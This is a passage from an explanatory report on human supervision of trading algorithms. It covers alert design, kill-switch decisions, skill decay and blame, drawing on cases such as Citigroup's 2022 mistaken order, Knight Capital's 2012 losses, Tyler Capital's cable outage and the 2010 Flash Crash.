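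A threshold can also miss a serious fault when each loss is small. An alert for losses of more than $100 on a trade would never go off for the program that lost $60 at a time to vanishing offers, even though one such loss every ten seconds adds up to $172,800 in eight hours. A second alert, on the day's total loss, would catch it.

Another improvement is to show the most important alerts first. In May 2018, the monitoring system at the London trading arm of the US bank Citigroup did not rank alerts by value or urgency, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. To move a client's holding from another bank, Citigroup had to buy and sell 3.5 million shares in one company at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the alert about the purchase and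 sent part of that order again. The system did not link the two orders, and staff saw the alert about the sale only after the closing auction had ended. The bank bought two million shares without selling any and lost $2.7 million.

### Selling $444 billion by mistake

The same part of Citigroup made a far larger mistake on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a London trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares through an execution algorithm. The order form had one box for the order's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

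The trader did check its size. But a price feed was down and the software priced each unit at minus one, so the field the trader looked at showed minus 58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole order or click "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading the rest of the list. One warning concerned the order's total value, but the PRA adds that it was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data. The software's "hard" limits, which traders could not override, stopped $248 billion of the order. A second window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

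| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Controls blocked before the algorithm started | $255 billion |
| The algorithm received | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended after it started | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped $418 billion of the order, or 94%. The algorithm had sold little of the rest because it was set to spread the sales over the day. Even so, a European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

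Two teams should have noticed. The first, which watched orders from the bank's own traders, had been trying for a year to fill a vacancy. Its staff were on leave that morning and had handed over to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders within six seconds but did not raise them with anyone. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, ringing other desks and searching the news for the cause. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed the desk at 9:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

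The trader had already cancelled the order, at 9:10. At 9:07 the trader had opened a different screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen should have shown a position of plus $1.075 billion, but it showed minus $800 million, and the figure was growing fast.

Both times, the trader compared a number with what they expected to see. Minus 58,000,000 matched, so the trader carried on, but minus $800 million was so far off that the mistake was obvious. Watching a few totals the trader could predict worked better that morning than hundreds of alerts.

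### Why the warnings didn't work

Unlike the false alarms in the invented example, most of the 711 warnings were true, though hundreds of them described the same mistake. But traders may well have learned from earlier pop-ups to click through them. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a warning that turned out to matter, and explained that traders often received the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal reviews that year found that managers in another part of the share-trading business did not monitor how traders overrode such warnings, so those managers could hardly have known whether anyone still read them.

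The FCA criticised the pop-up's design and said that good pop-ups make traders pause and think. A shorter list would surely have been better, but the trader also accepted a second window that contained a single total, more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. A limit that nobody could dismiss would have been safer. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it cancelled any basket of shares worth more than $4 billion. London introduced the same limit 11 days after the accident. The two regulators fined the bank a total of about £61.6 million.

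The Citigroup case also shows how raising a threshold can weaken a control. One control suspended an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the limit from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. The change made sense at the time, because large price moves were no longer a sign of a faulty order. By 2022 the limit was too loose. The control suspended only eight of the orders, and the FCA says it would have suspended more at 5%.

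An alarm can also fail without anyone knowing, as Bainbridge warned. In May 2021 Citigroup's software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in one share. A bug had disabled the control that should have caught duplicate orders, so the bank's monitoring staff received no alert, and the exchange noticed first. The software generated 1,066,493 orders before the bank stopped it, which would have taken about half an hour at that rate.

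### A second person watching

European regulation requires firms to have someone besides the trader watch the algorithm. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the FCA reproduces in its handbook, a firm must monitor all its algorithmic trading for signs of disorder, in real time, whenever it is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must either the firm's risk managers or an independent control team. The UK version, in a chapter called *Resilience of Trading Systems*, counts a team as independent if it does not report to the trader and can challenge him, and allows the team to belong to another company. The people monitoring must respond to problems "in a timely manner" and act to fix them where necessary.

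The firm's system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. A parallel EU regulation for exchanges sets the same limit, on the grounds that alerts must be almost instantaneous to be effective. Five seconds is still long enough for the faulty market maker, which buys 500 shares a second, to buy another 2,500.

The five-second deadline applies to the software, not to the person who reads the alert. Citigroup's first alerts appeared within seconds, but the e-mail from the second team came about 35 minutes after the trader sent the order. Knight Capital's staff also received warning e-mails before the losses of August 2012 but did not act on them. A regulator can much more easily check how quickly a system produces an alert than whether anyone is paying attention to it.

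A second watcher is valuable if the two people miss different things. Suppose a trader and a risk manager each miss one fault in five. If their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same fault only once in 25. But their lapses may well be related, since both may rely on the same late price feed and each may relax knowing the other is watching. The risk manager may also be responsible for dozens of programs and not know what is normal for this one. At Citigroup, one team was short of staff and the other had too strict a filter, and the trader still had to find the mistake alone.

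### Boredom nobody has measured

Researchers have very little direct evidence about boredom in trading firms. In 2016 Lange and colleagues called the research that treats automated trading as a cultural phenomenon "a small but growing literature", and most of the fieldwork has been about other topics, such as secrecy, emotion and what traders know. Stories of traders dozing at night or checking their phones for alerts suggest that attention is a problem, but they don't measure how many faults a supervisor notices in the first hour compared with the sixth. Accident reports can't provide this evidence either, because regulators investigate only the cases in which people missed something.

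A firm could measure how its supervisors' attention changes over a shift by adding fake faults to their screens at random times and recording how many they notice. Airports similarly add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. As soon as a supervisor noticed a fake fault, the firm would have to tell him it was fake so that he didn't stop a program that was working properly. The tests might also reduce the boredom they were meant to measure, because they would give supervisors something to find on quiet days.

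## When do traders stop a running algorithm?

A trader who notices something odd has to decide whether it is serious enough to stop the algorithm. Traders seldom know for certain that anything is wrong, and they learn to distrust their own urge to interfere.

### Five triggers

Interviews and accident reports point to five main reasons for stopping:

1. The program's losses pass a limit. Min and Borch describe using the kill switch in this situation as routine.
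2. Price data arrive late, or two sources disagree. The manager of a small quantitative fund told Beunza and colleagues that a model with delayed data isn't trading on reliable information, so "you have to shut that down".
3. Prices move far outside the range on which quants tested the model.
4. News breaks that the model can't read, such as a takeover rumour.
5. The supervisor can no longer see what the program is doing, although it may be working perfectly.

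Technical trouble is common enough that stopping an algorithm is an ordinary part of the job. One Foresight interviewee said that an outside firm his business relied on failed several times a month. Traders then have to find out whose fault the trouble is. Some ring the exchange and others check its status page, but the manager with the "anti-traders" said that the page was sometimes wrong, and sometimes crashed because everybody was looking at it.

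A sudden price move is harder to interpret. The small fund's model sold its holdings after an unexplained move. But a hedge fund manager in the same study said if he found no news, he would normally assume somebody had mistyped an order and expect the price to bounce back. A burst of chat messages from puzzled traders at other firms helped him recognise something more serious.

### When is it worth stopping?

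In money terms, a firm should stop a program if the chance of a fault, multiplied by the loss that stopping would prevent, is greater than the cost of stopping.

Suppose the invented market maker's holding is rising for no obvious reason, and the supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault. A fault would lose $20,000 a minute. Stopping the program while a developer checks it would cost $6,000 in missed profit. Whether he should stop it depends on how long he would take to find out if it is faulty while it keeps running.

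| Minutes until he knows | Loss if there is a fault | Average loss at a 10% chance | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40,000 | $4,000 | Leave it running |
| 3 | $60,000 | $6,000 | No difference |
| 10 | $200,000 | $20,000 | Stop |
| 30 | $600,000 | $60,000 | Stop |

A supervisor who can check an algorithm quickly can wait before stopping it, but one who has to track down a developer should stop it before asking questions.

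Delay in the stopping itself has the opposite effect, so slow approvals can make a sensible stop look pointless. If the supervisor needs eight of the ten minutes to get permission, stopping prevents only the last two minutes of losses, worth $4,000 on average. By the rule, asking is no longer worthwhile, even though a faulty program would lose $160,000 while he waited for an answer.

Real supervisors have to guess all these numbers. The rule also counts only the firm's own money, which matters when many firms apply it at once.

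### Two cut cables

Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff, once stopped its program with no sign of a fault. The firm trades futures at high speed with its own money, mainly on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and has used only machine-learning-based trading since 2014.

The program ran on a server in the exchange's data centre in Aurora, Illinois, and staff in London watched it over a transatlantic network. The network provider had two cables, far apart so that one accident was unlikely to cut both. In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both cables.

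The server in Aurora carried on trading, but the staff could no longer follow its orders closely. Min and Borch describe what they did next:

1. An automatic alert told them that they had lost their monitoring, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had already written.
2. He and the firm's engineers contacted the network provider and the exchange to find the cause and judge the risk. He also turned on a manual monitoring tool that CME provided.
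3. The tool was slightly slower than the lost connection. He decided that it wasn't good enough and used the kill switch, which took the firm out of the market.
4. When the network returned about twelve hours later, staff checked the system and reconciled every order. They kept a backup network running for another twelve hours and reviewed how well they had responded.

The broken cables meant that staff might take longer to notice a fault, though they did not make one more likely. In the invented case, if the chance of a fault were 1%, stopping would pay only if a fault could go unnoticed for more than half an hour. Tyler Capital still had a tool that was nearly as fast as the old connection, so on money alone its head of trading may have been too cautious. Min and Borch don't say how much profit the firm missed. They stress that it felt vulnerable because it relied on a network it did not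 control.

The firm took almost 30 minutes to use the kill switch, which Min and Borch concede is slow compared with algorithms that respond in microseconds. They think the firm would have responded much faster to a serious fault in its trading system, but the cable break isn't evidence of that.

Min and Borch began interviewing at the firm that November and did not see the episode themselves. They reconstructed it from interviews with 18 people and from internal documents, including the incident report, and compared accounts from different teams and levels of seniority.

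In autumn 2018, Tyler Capital hired a US law firm to test how it would handle a much worse accident. In the scenario, the program's strategies combined to build up huge positions and start a market panic while the usual monitoring was broken. Engineers had to loosen some controls because the program wasn't normally allowed to do what the scenario required. Lawyers then questioned the firm as a regulator would. The law firm, which Tyler Capital was paying, called the existing protections "extremely strong", though Tyler Capital's staff also found monitoring procedures to tighten.

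### Ninety-seven e-mails

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital had far stronger reasons to stop but took longer to do so. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident back nine years.

Knight's order router split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when a parent order was complete, and nobody tested whether the function still worked.

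In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

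After the market opened, customers' orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders after it had bought or sold enough. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about four million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff saw the problem almost at once, because a large position was building in an account with a limit of $2 million. But Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

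Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg then started up on those servers too.

The loss of more than $460 million averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, leaving the router running with even a 1% chance of a fault would cost $100,000 a minute on average, and a runaway position made a fault far more likely than that. Stopping the router would also have been expensive, because it handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and customers were waiting for their orders. But a few minutes' interruption would almost certainly have cost less than one more minute of Power Peg.

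By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of others. A kill switch would have kept these positions small, though it could not have reversed trades already made.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its market-making desks mistakenly quoted prices based on test data left over from a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

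These findings come from a settlement in which Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying them (SEC, 2013). The comparison with Tyler Capital is also a little unfair, because Tyler Capital had no customers to cut off and could leave the market at any time.

### When everyone stops at once

Stopping an algorithm early protects the firm, but it can harm the market if many firms do so at once. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-known example.

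According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the Kansas City fund's algorithm sold futures at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs predicted from this selling that prices would fall further, and sold too. The fall spread from futures to shares, some of which traded at one cent, and US markets lost about $1 trillion in less than half an hour.

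During the fall, many share-trading programs stopped because their price feeds didn't match. HFT firms buy fast price feeds directly from each exchange and check them against a slower public feed that combines all the exchanges. From 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities reached the public feed at least five seconds late, and in some cases more than 20 seconds late, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). These delays continued for more than five minutes. The exchange's direct feeds were about 0.008 seconds late on average, so a program that compared the two could receive very different prices for the same share. Stopping was prudent because either price could have been wrong.

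Other firms stopped because falling prices triggered their risk limits. Some may also have feared that exchanges would cancel trades made at absurd prices. According to the official report, quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned From The Flash Crash*, uncertainty about such cancellations can make firms less willing to trade. Suppose a firm buys a share for $20 during the crash and sells it elsewhere for $25. If an exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold a share it doesn't own and may have to pay $40 to replace it.

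When several firms take these precautions at once, prices can fall further. Suppose ten firms each bid for 1,000 shares at $99.98 and for another 1,000 at every cent below that. A sale of 10,000 shares fills all the bids at $99.98 and none below. If eight of the firms have stopped because of late data, the same sale pushes the price down to $99.94. If one of the remaining two has a program that stops after a four-cent fall, the next seller finds only one bidder at each price. Every firm may have applied its stopping rule correctly, because none has to pay for the sellers' losses.

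Some precautions also add sellers. A stop-loss order automatically sells a holding when the price falls to a set level. That sale may push the price down to the level somebody else has chosen, which triggers another sale. Nobody else can see these orders until they are triggered, so traders can't tell how many are waiting.

### Did late data matter?

Researchers disagree about how much the data checks contributed. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, wrote the official report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Min and Borch say it gave these pauses less than "a dominant role", but they also cite researchers who consider the data problem critical. MacKenzie takes a similar but more tentative view, suggesting that failed checks might have shut down many share-trading programs.

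The timing can't settle the argument. The New York Stock Exchange was handling record quotation traffic that day, so the rush of trading may have delayed the data, or the delays may have caused the rush. Firms' logs would be better evidence because they could show which check stopped each program. Even with the logs, a program that stopped because of late data might have stopped a second later because of the price.

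The claim that everyone left the market also fits shares better than futures. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records for the futures, found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, trading heavily but holding only small positions. It concludes that they did not cause the crash. But traders who keep their positions small can't absorb a sale as large as the Kansas City fund's for long, even if they keep their algorithms running.

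One stop seems to have helped, a five-second pause in futures trading that CME's software triggered automatically. Slides from the SEC and CFTC (2010) date the start of the rebound to that pause. The pause held back both buyers and sellers, whereas a single firm that stops withdraws its bids while others keep selling. Earlier pauses on the New York Stock Exchange had not helped, probably because the same shares also traded elsewhere. Orders moved to Nasdaq and overwhelmed its systems.

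CME Group (2010) therefore urged regulators to require similar pauses across all markets. It had an interest in recommending its own method, but the failure of the New York pauses supports its case for uniform rules.

In 2011, a fund manager told Beunza and colleagues that the Flash Crash could not happen in Europe, where exchanges switched to an auction for several minutes if a price moved too far. The sudden fall in European shares after Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022 suggests he was too confident, though the auctions may have kept it from getting worse.

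### Two theories of accidents

Min and Borch use two older theories to explain how careful firms can produce an unstable market. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the first, normal-accident theory, from the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interactions, in which parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can immediately understand. Safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions. The data checks in 2010 are an example, since each one protected a firm and changed the market for the others.

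High-reliability theory gives more reason for hope. It comes from studies of organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Researchers credit this record to five habits: looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations, paying close attention to daily operations, preparing to recover from errors, and letting the person who knows most take charge, whatever their rank.

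Min and Borch find all five at Tyler Capital. The first four fit well. Their evidence for the fifth is that the head of trading, rather than the machine-learning specialists, led the response. But he was also a senior manager, so the episode can't show whether the firm would have deferred to a junior engineer who knew more.

Min and Borch argue that both theories take too little account of what lies outside the organisation. A trading firm that withdraws leaves other firms with fewer people to trade with, whereas an aircraft carrier that cancels a dangerous landing doesn't make other carriers less safe. They therefore want both reliable firms and rules for the market as a whole.

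One of their suggestions is to require market makers to stay in the market longer when conditions are bad. In 2021, the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam had the same requirement and waived it in extreme volatility, when other traders need market makers most.

A stronger duty would be hard to write. A market maker could satisfy it with a bid of one cent, so the rule would have to limit how far a quote could be from the current price. A firm with suspect data would then have to trade at prices it didn't trust. Min and Borch accept that firms must still be able to use the kill switch. Regulators could allow a firm to stop for a fault in its own systems but not merely because prices had fallen. In 2010, though, the late data came from an exchange, and it isn't obvious whether such a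 rule would have allowed firms to stop.

### Stops by people and stops by code

The head of trading at Tyler Capital decided for himself to stop, as did the Citigroup trader who cancelled the mistaken order in 2022. In the Flash Crash, most of the important decisions were automated, including the data checks and CME's pause. Min and Borch cite estimates that US markets have about 14 much smaller flash crashes on an average trading day. Most go largely unnoticed, so only code could respond to them.

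Code is better than a person at stopping an algorithm when every second of delay loses money and someone can define the danger in advance. In another part of Knight, certain strategies shut down automatically once their losses passed a limit. A similar control on the router would probably have saved the firm. But a program can't ring the exchange to ask whether the data are wrong, and it will stop for a harmless delay just as it would for a real fault. People are better at handling those cases and at deciding when it is safe to start again.

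Code also makes firms more likely to stop at the same time, because many of them run similar checks on the same data. People's decisions vary more, but they still influence one another. The hedge fund manager who checked with his bank contacts every day would presumably have stopped trading if all of them had. Beunza and colleagues speculate that traders who take advice from former colleagues with similar backgrounds may set off waves of similar reactions.

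European law requires firms to be able to stop their algorithms but gives little guidance on when they should. The EU's main law on financial markets, in effect since 2018, requires "effective" controls and arrangements for dealing with failures, without defining them. The more detailed regulation that requires real-time monitoring also requires a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. The firms Min and Borch studied generally had such a function.

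Having a kill switch is easier than knowing when to use it. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A firm can provide this guidance by writing down who may use the switch and which signs are enough to justify it, and then practising the procedure. A single list of signs written by a regulator for all firms would be riskier, because a common trigger would send them all out of the market at the same moment. In 2010, firms at least paused on different combinations of signals.

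## Could algorithm supervisors trade by hand in a crisis?

A firm that stops its algorithms still owns whatever they bought, and it may have clients waiting for a price. Someone then has to trade by hand. A supervisor who once worked in a pit or on a dealing desk may not have done this for years, and a younger one may never have.

### Lost, or never learned

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A veteran who becomes a supervisor may still know how to sell a large holding without alarming the market, but he is slower at it, no longer sure how other traders will react, and needs a refresher. A recruit who has only ever watched programs never learned to trade by hand and needs to be taught from the start, ideally before the veterans who could teach him retire.

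An executive at a US agency broker, which trades for clients rather than for itself, told Beunza and colleagues that traders were gradually losing the instincts and tacit knowledge they had developed on the floor. He also said that brokers had laid off desks that specialised in particular sectors, and that computer-based traders made markets in only the 200 most-traded stocks. If he is right, brokers lost much of the skill by laying off the people who had it, rather than because traders fell out of practice.

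He was the only person in the Foresight study who did not use computer-based trading, and the researchers included him for contrast. They noted that traders might no longer need floor skills in an automated market. That is a fair point about a normal day, but a supervisor whose program has just stopped may still need those skills.

Some of the same researchers took the loss more seriously in *Impersonal efficiency and the dangers of a fully automated securities exchange* (2011). Beunza, MacKenzie and colleagues argue there that mistrust of floor brokers and specialists drove automation for four decades and eroded human judgement in markets.

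### What pilots have to practise

Airlines have worried about the same problem for longer. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, compare high-frequency trading with aviation and conclude that traders' skills at controlling trades are "likely to be out of date". They blame lack of practice and the spread of trading across several exchanges. Because of that spread, even experienced traders who had kept their skills might not know where to send an order.

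Pilots used to learn to "aviate, navigate and communicate", but since computers took over much of the work in the cockpit, they have learned to aviate, communicate and manage systems. Relying on automation has weakened their manual skills, such as recovering from a stall or climbing away after a missed approach to a runway. Pilots at least have to retrain regularly, though critics want the training rules updated for newer aircraft.

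The comparison with flying is useful, but trading differs in two important ways. A trading firm with no clients can cancel its orders and leave the market, whereas someone has to fly a plane until it lands. A person trading by hand also has to compete with faster machines, while a plane is no faster on autopilot than under manual control. Baxter and Cartlidge put a person's reaction time to a simple signal at 150 to 200 milliseconds and the fastest trades at about 10 microseconds.

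Training for traders would also go out of date sooner than pilots' training. One type of aviation data link took 30 years to go from an idea to a requirement for some flights in Europe, while trading firms typically introduce new algorithms every few weeks. Baxter and Cartlidge themselves warn against copying aviation blindly, because following a checklist can make an emergency worse.

Their case for skill decay among traders rests on this analogy and on psychology. They did not test any traders, and neither did Beunza and colleagues. Their closest evidence is a laboratory experiment by Cartlidge and Dave Cliff, in which people traded alongside simple robots. A bug made the robots trade at absurd prices, and nobody noticed until the researchers analysed the results. That suggests people can miss a fault even in a very simple market, but it doesn't suggest they were once better at spotting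 it. To measure decay, someone would have to test the same traders' manual dealing before they became supervisors and again years later.

### Quoting prices

Quoting is the hardest task for people to take over from a program. Some firms tried to quote by hand during the Flash Crash, after their automated systems paused. Volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could trade only some of their usual securities, according to the official report's executive summary, reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

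For example, suppose the invented market maker has a half-spread of 2 cents and needs three seconds to enter new quotes. If a share's price takes three seconds, on average, to move 2 cents in a hectic market, he can keep up with only one share. In a calmer market, where the same move took thirty seconds, he could manage ten.

A trader working by hand can handle more shares if he quotes wider prices, because he needs to change them less often. If the price moves up and down at random, the average time it takes to move a given distance grows with the square of that distance, so a 10-cent move takes 25 times as long as a 2-cent move. If the price falls steadily, the 10-cent move takes only five times as long.

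| Half-spread | Time between changes, price wandering | Shares one trader can quote | Time between changes, price falling | Shares one trader can quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 3 seconds | 1 | 3 seconds | 1 |
| 4 cents | 12 seconds | 4 | 6 seconds | 2 |
| 10 cents | 75 seconds | 25 | 15 seconds | 5 |

These figures overstate what a trader could do, because real price moves come in bursts and several shares usually need attention at once. Even by these figures, a firm that normally quotes 500 shares would need 100 people to quote them by hand in a falling market, and their prices would be five times as far from fair value as usual.

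No amount of practice would remove this limit. Before trading again in 2010, traders had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel their trades and whether their systems could cope with the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. The official account does not suggest that they had forgotten how to deal, and recent practice would not have removed these worries.

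Slowing the market would help people only if it slowed a great deal. Baxter and Cartlidge mention a proposal from Nanex, a market data firm, that every quote should last at least 50 milliseconds, which is still less than a third of the time a person needs to react.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a better arrangement, because people on its floor still took over when the exchange's system slowed trading in a share. On 6 May 2010, the number of these slowdowns began to climb well above normal at about 1 p.m., more than an hour and a half before the crash. Beunza and Millo argue that this mixture of people and algorithms makes the exchange more resilient to shocks.

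The floor's market makers may well have calmed trading in some shares that afternoon, since they had time to look for buyers. But sellers who didn't want to wait could go to Nasdaq. The market makers' skill is also hard to separate from the effect of the pause, because the five-second pause in futures seems to have helped without any floor traders. A fair test would compare NYSE shares that floor traders handled with shares that merely stopped trading for the same length of time.

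### Closing a position and working an order

Closing a position is much easier. If the invented market maker stops while it holds 2,000 shares, its supervisor can sell them with one order. If the price is falling by a dollar a minute, a half-minute delay costs $1,000, which would not ruin the firm. The supervisor needs to know what the firm owns, have a working connection to the exchange and be allowed to trade. The "anti-traders" closed positions by hand as an ordinary part of their job.

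A person can't close a position by hand if it is too large or spread across too many holdings. Knight Capital's 45-minute malfunction left it with unwanted positions in 154 stocks, worth about $43 million each on average. A trader could type 154 orders in a morning, but a $43 million order would push the price against him unless he split it up or found someone to take the whole position. The best way to keep the job manageable by hand is to limit the position while the program is still running.

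An exchange outage creates a different problem, because even a supervisor who can trade by hand may find nobody to trade with. The manager of a small quantitative fund told Beunza and colleagues that alternative European venues follow the main exchange. If it stops, they stay open, but traders there "step back" once prices move far apart.

In an outage, it helps to know whom to call. The manager of one trading venue said he had recently phoned its members about a data problem. One member was glad he called, because someone there had accidentally switched off an automatic protection in all its markets. Knowing whom to call doesn't depend on speed, but supervisors can lose this skill if they stop talking to people outside the firm.

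Large client orders are the most promising work for people to do by hand, because clients often want them done slowly. The fund whose sale preceded the Flash Crash had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, or fewer than 250 a minute. On 6 May the fund used one algorithm that took account only of volume, and sold the same number in 20 minutes, or 3,750 a minute.

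A person can sell 250 contracts a minute, say in five orders of 50. But the comparison doesn't prove that people did the job better, because the earlier algorithms also had better instructions and the market was already under stress on 6 May. Nanex also disputes that the algorithm was reckless. According to Baxter and Cartlidge, Nanex analysed the trades and found that the algorithm waited for buyers to accept its price instead of selling at whatever price they offered.

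Skill decay probably matters most for working a large order by hand, because the trader has to judge whether buyers are running out and whether to wait. A person has time to make that judgement, and someone who has made it hundreds of times is likely to do it better. But even a trader in perfect practice couldn't quote prices in 500 stocks by hand.

### Thirty-eight seconds in sterling

Officials raised their clearest concern about the people on duty after the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), the pound began to drop from $1.26 at three seconds past 12:07 a.m. and reached its low of $1.1491 on one of the main trading platforms 38 seconds later.

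London's sterling traders had gone home, and some banks had left the pound to staff in other time zones who were less experienced in trading it. They probably had lower risk limits and less appetite for risk, and may have known less about which algorithms suited the conditions. According to the Bank for International Settlements, this appears to have made the fall worse and may have delayed the recovery.

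It based this view on what market participants said, not on any test of the staff. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, also mentions lower risk limits and lower risk appetite as a possible cause, but says it is hard to know how much weight to give each explanation.

Other causes could account for much of the fall. Banks' data suggest that hedging and clients' orders could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion as the pound dropped, while only a little over £2 billion changed hands on the two main venues in ten minutes. Markets are also fragile at night, whoever is working. Bank of England staff estimated that a given rise in volatility widened the gap between buying and selling prices nearly seven times as much at night as during the day, though the margin of error was wide.

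In the first minute, the gap widened about as much as their night-time estimate predicted, but after that it widened more than predicted. So if inexperience mattered, it was probably in those later minutes, when people had to decide whether to return to the market. Many firms had stopped quoting for between two and 30 minutes, and a number of them needed a manager's permission to restart.

None of this is quite skill decay. A dealer in Tokyo may trade yen expertly every day and still hesitate over the pound. A low risk limit would hold back even the best sterling trader in London. Some traders worried that dealing at such extreme prices could get them into trouble, which has more to do with rules than ability.

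Some intermediaries said market participants now carried out clients' stop-loss orders with less regard for their effect on prices. One reason they gave was that firms had become less confident that they could handle these orders with discretion. A firm that doubts its traders' judgement may follow the order mechanically, which gives the traders even less practice in using it.

### When people did take over

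People did replace machines, at least briefly, on 15 January 2015. The Swiss central bank had stopped holding down the franc, which rose about 41% against the euro in 20 minutes. Automated market makers withdrew, and several banks' electronic prices could not keep up. Customers went back to voice trading, in which a person gives the price, then returned to electronic trading after adjusting their systems.

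So some banks still had people who could quote a price in 2015, but they may have been voice dealers who did it every day rather than supervisors returning to an old skill. The central bank also helped by trading within a range of prices, which gave others the confidence to come back. People withdraw too. In the sterling fall, some firms stopped voice trading before they stopped electronic trading, and the Bank for International Settlements points out that prices also jumped in older markets where people did all the trading.

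Traders who say they take over from their algorithms when markets become volatile, as some of Seyfert's interviewees did, are therefore right that a person can do this in some situations. A takeover rumour affects one share and may take minutes to confirm, so a trader can deal with it. But in 2010, thousands of securities moved at once. A desk that handles rumours well could easily overestimate how well it would cope on such a day.

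### Practice

Fieldworkers describe sensible drills, such as surprise shutdowns and Tyler Capital's mock crisis, but these do little to prepare people to trade. A supervisor could do well in them without ever having sold anything by hand.

Baxter and Cartlidge repeat Bainbridge's last irony, that the automatic systems which least need people often require the most operator training. Training for the easier tasks need not be expensive. A supervisor could close a small position by hand once a month. If he got 2 cents a share less than the program on 1,000 shares, the lesson would cost $20. He could also practise selling by telephone while the exchange is working normally, so that he doesn't make his first call during an outage.

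Such practice would teach him the controls and the contacts, but not how to judge a market during a panic. For that, a firm could replay a day such as 6 May 2010 in a simulator, with some prices arriving late and no hint of when the fall will end. But the prices are recorded, so they would follow the same path even if he sold 10,000 contracts in the exercise.

Daily auctions give the NYSE's market makers practice in one manual skill, so an emergency auction is not entirely new to them. But the auctions don't prepare them to quote hundreds of stocks by hand at once. When the floor closed in March 2020, electronic trading continued without them, though at somewhat worse prices.

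## Who is blamed when a supervised algorithm fails?

A supervisor who stops a faulty program too late, or trades badly by hand afterwards, may be blamed for a loss that began in someone else's code. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens with automated systems generally. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, so that the technology still looks faultless, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

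### The nearest person

One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, US accident investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

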